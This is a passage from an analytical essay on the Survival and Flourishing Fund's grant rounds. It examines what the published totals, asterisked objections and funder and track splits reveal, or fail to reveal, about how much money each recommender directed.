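They show very little. Each amount in the table may combine money from as many as five recommenders with a final adjustment by Tallinn. SFF has not published the five budgets, the value curves or the adjustments. For any one organisation, a reader sees only the total on the left of this sum:

G = c1 + c2 + c3 + c4 + c5 + t

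Here G is the organisation's S-process figure, c1 to c5 are the amounts from each recommender's budget, and t is any amount Tallinn added or subtracted at the end. Calculating how much money one recommender directed requires knowing that person's contribution to every organisation. The table gives 32 totals, which depend on 160 contributions and 32 possible adjustments, and a huge number of combinations would produce the same totals.

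AddisCoder's S-process figure, for instance, was $5,000. If the software allocated $1,000 at a time, as in the rounds Mowshowitz described, that money could have come from five turns by one recommender or one turn by each of the five. Even a large shift in power between recommenders can leave a grant unchanged. In the earlier example, Y received $50,000 whether A or B had the larger budget.

An assumption about the budgets narrows the range a little. If the five recommenders had equal shares of the $8.588 million and Tallinn changed nothing, each directed about $1.72 million. If the largest share was instead twice the smallest, as in 2021-H2, each share would be between about $0.95 million and $2.86 million. At least one recommender could then have paid for the Redwood grant alone. These figures are only illustrative, because Tallinn decides in each round how far to defer to each recommender.

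Six of the 32 S-process figures are exact multiples of $50,000, when chance would produce fewer than one, which suggests that someone chose those amounts. An applicant may have asked for exactly that much, a recommender may have ended a curve there, or Tallinn may have rounded the result. The table does not show which of these happened.

A recommender can also influence the results without directing any money, for example by talking a colleague out of a grant. And a recommender who funds a popular organisation may mostly be replacing money that others would have given it, in which case the grant would have been nearly as large without that recommender.

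### Enthusiasm and objections

SFF says the process generally favours what at least one recommender is excited to fund. This gives some indication of how the grants arose, but not all of the 32 grants necessarily had an enthusiastic recommender. Several recommenders with a mild interest in an organisation could also have funded it after giving enough to their favourites.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of the 2024 round that everyone's top priorities always get funded. If that also held in 2022-H1, each recommender's favourite probably appears somewhere in the table. It may not be near the top, since a small organisation can only use so much money. Redwood's $1.274 million is therefore not evidence that all five recommenders supported Redwood.

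The other clue is the asterisk beside the $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center, which promotes legal rights for nature. The Survival and Flourishing Fund adds one asterisk for each recommender who publicly disendorses a grant, so one recommender objected to this grant, but it still went ahead. The objector presumably gave it nothing, in which case the money came from one or more of the other four recommenders, or from Tallinn.

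SFF does not give the objector's reasons or show whether the objection had any effect, such as persuading a supporter to give less than planned.

Some recommenders may have disapproved of the other 31 grants, since a grant received an asterisk only if a recommender chose to object publicly, and few ever have. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round had no asterisks, and neither did its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). There were also none in the second half of 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed another $24,000 for the Earth Law Center. The original objector may no longer have been a recommender, or may not have thought a smaller grant worth a public objection.

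Later rounds confirm that objections do not work as vetoes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) marks Ovelle Bio with two asterisks, which it defines as two or more disendorsements, yet Ovelle was still due $667,000. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute received $119,000 with two asterisks, after receiving $261,000 with none in 2022-H1.

### What the recommenders were free to publish

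Three of the five recommenders agreed to be named: Malo Bourgon, Catherine Olsson and Nell Watson. SFF's rules allowed all five to publish their own early and final inputs, provided they protected applicants and anonymous colleagues.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows publication of one recommender's figures, though it acknowledges that they could make another's somewhat easier to reverse-engineer. It asks people not to deliberately try to unmask anonymous recommenders, which it calls disrespectful to those who gave their time on condition of anonymity.

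The risk follows from the sum at the start of this section. If outsiders knew what four recommenders had contributed to a grant, they could subtract those amounts from the total to get a good estimate of the fifth recommender's contribution. With two recommenders anonymous, full disclosure by the other three would leave a remainder that combined the two anonymous contributions with any adjustment by Tallinn. A recommender's inputs are also curves, and outsiders would need the budgets, which were up to Tallinn, to convert them into contributions.

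Even without the budgets, a recommender's early and final curves would show which organisations they thought better or worse of after talking to the others. That would give some idea of who had been persuasive. None of the three named recommenders appears to have published these curves.

Recommenders from other rounds have disclosed more, though usually as opinions rather than numbers. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI*, Todd (2025) discussed organisations he thought could use more than the 2024 round gave them. SFF gave about $250,000 to SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. He also thought the Center for AI Safety and its political arm could use more than the roughly $2.7 million they received between them.

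This is useful to other donors, but it does not show how much of the round's money Todd controlled. He may have given SecureBio a lot from a small budget, or very little from a large one because he preferred other applicants.

### Splits by funder

In some other rounds, SFF has shown which donor paid for what. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for 2021-H2 has three funders, whose grants add up as follows:

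- Jaan Tallinn: $8.859 million
- The Casey and Family Foundation: $500,000
- Jed McCaleb: $250,000

The two smaller funders each backed one grantee, and Tallinn also funded both. Lightcone received $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation and $380,000 from Tallinn. A research collaboration between BERI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley received $250,000 from McCaleb and $248,000 from Tallinn. Six recommenders advised on the round, and the table does not show which of them favoured either grant.

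The 2026 Main Round has a similar split on a much larger scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Tallinn as a funder of every grant and Moskovitz as a funder of about 60% of them, with a separate amount for each man. For Lightcone, it recommended $178,000 from Tallinn and $3.011 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn also pledged up to $493,000 in matching funds. Excluding this pledge, Moskovitz accounts for 94% of the funding recommended for Lightcone.

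Moskovitz's larger contribution to Lightcone is surprising because, in early 2025, Todd had listed Lightcone among the organisations that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, had recently stopped funding. The separate figures for each funder show that Moskovitz's money was going to Lightcone again, through SFF, which a single total would not have shown. They do not show why he gave so much more than Tallinn. He may have trusted Lightcone's supporters among the recommenders more than Tallinn did, or one of the funders may have changed the amount at the end.

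For 2022-H1, with Tallinn as the only funder, a split of this kind would add nothing.

### Splits by group of recommenders

The 2024 round comes closer to showing what each recommender wanted. SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six people and two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness, of three people each. Mowshowitz, on the Freedom Track, was told to emphasise freedom more, especially where it interacts with AI, but not to ignore everything else.

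For each grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published four amounts. Three are the sums recommended by the members of each track. The fourth came from the synthetic mean recommender, which used everyone's averaged curves. The money divided up like this:

| Source of the recommendation | People | Total | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $11.78 million | $1.96 million |
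| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29 million | $1.10 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26 million | $0.75 million |
| Synthetic mean recommender | – | $1.69 million | – |

The average for the Freedom Track fits Mowshowitz's remark that his decisions alone affected on the order of $1 million. But the averages don't show differences within a track, so one of the six Main Track recommenders could have directed several times as much as another.

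Of the 80 grants in the list, 39 come entirely from a single column: 14 from the Main Track, 15 from Freedom, 7 from Fairness and 3 from the synthetic mean. They account for about 35% of the $19.01 million. This is good evidence that the S-process often funds organisations that most of the recommenders would not have funded, as SFF intended. However, a column can represent more than one person. All six members of the Main Track could have contributed to the $639,000 grant to MATS Research, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which came entirely from that track.

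Small amounts are also easy to mistake for indifference. The Freedom Track's total for METR, which tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, was $2,000. Mowshowitz admired METR but held back because it could raise money from many other donors. He still saw value in making small contributions to such organisations as an endorsement.

Ten of the 2022-H1 grantees appear in the 2024 list, some under new names:

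| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (formerly Alpenglow) | $1,037,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $28,000 |
| Simon Institute | $344,000 | – | – | $20,000 |
| FAR AI (formerly Language Model Safety Fund) | $313,000 | $11,000 | $21,000 | $37,000 |
| Topos Institute | – | $213,000 | – | – |
| Charter Cities Institute | – | $119,000 | – | – |
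| Rethink Priorities | $99,000 | – | – | – |
| Alignment in Complex Systems group | – | $12,000 | – | $52,000 |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $62,000 | – | – | – |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | – | $53,000 | – | – |
| Foresight Institute | $16,000 | $35,000 | – | – |

These 2024 figures do not establish which organisations each recommender supported in 2022. For example, Watson was a recommender in 2022-H1 and a member of the Freedom Track in 2024, and three of the ten organisations received money only from that track, but this does not show that she supported those three in 2022.

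The evidence is too weak to establish each recommender's influence. Any of the three members of the track could have been responsible for the 2024 grants. One member was Mowshowitz, who had regretted giving too little to one of the three organizations, the Topos Institute, in 2021. Another is anonymous. Two of the five people who chose the 2022-H1 grants are also unknown.

Each group's share of the money also changes quickly. The Freedom Track directed 17% of the money that SFF recommended in 2024 and, according to SFF's figures, 41% in 2025. The 2025 share was $13.99 million, an average of $4.66 million for each of the track's three members. Watson and Mowshowitz were on the track in both years. Because a group's average per member can quadruple from one round to the next, we can't infer from the 2024 figures how much anyone controlled in 2022.

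SFF warned that the tracks had become less meaningful in 2025 because recommenders often funded applications aimed at other tracks. Its totals support this. Applications that targeted freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82 million from all recommenders combined, so the Freedom Track must have given at least $2.17 million to applications that did not target freedom.

A recommender's weight may vary even within a round. After the 2025 round, SFF calculated what would have happened with more money. According to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it divided the first extra $5 million using the curves Tallinn had already drawn for deferring to each recommender. His curves did not extend beyond that amount, so SFF divided another $10 million among the recommenders in proportions based on those curves.

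METR would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $1.21 million of the full $15 million. SecureBio would have received $780,000 and $950,000 respectively, so most of its money would have come from the first $5 million. These figures show which organisations would benefit from a larger round, but they again combine all the recommenders. Separating each recommender's influence would require both the recommenders' own curves and Tallinn's curves for deferring to each of them, and SFF has published neither for 2022-H1.
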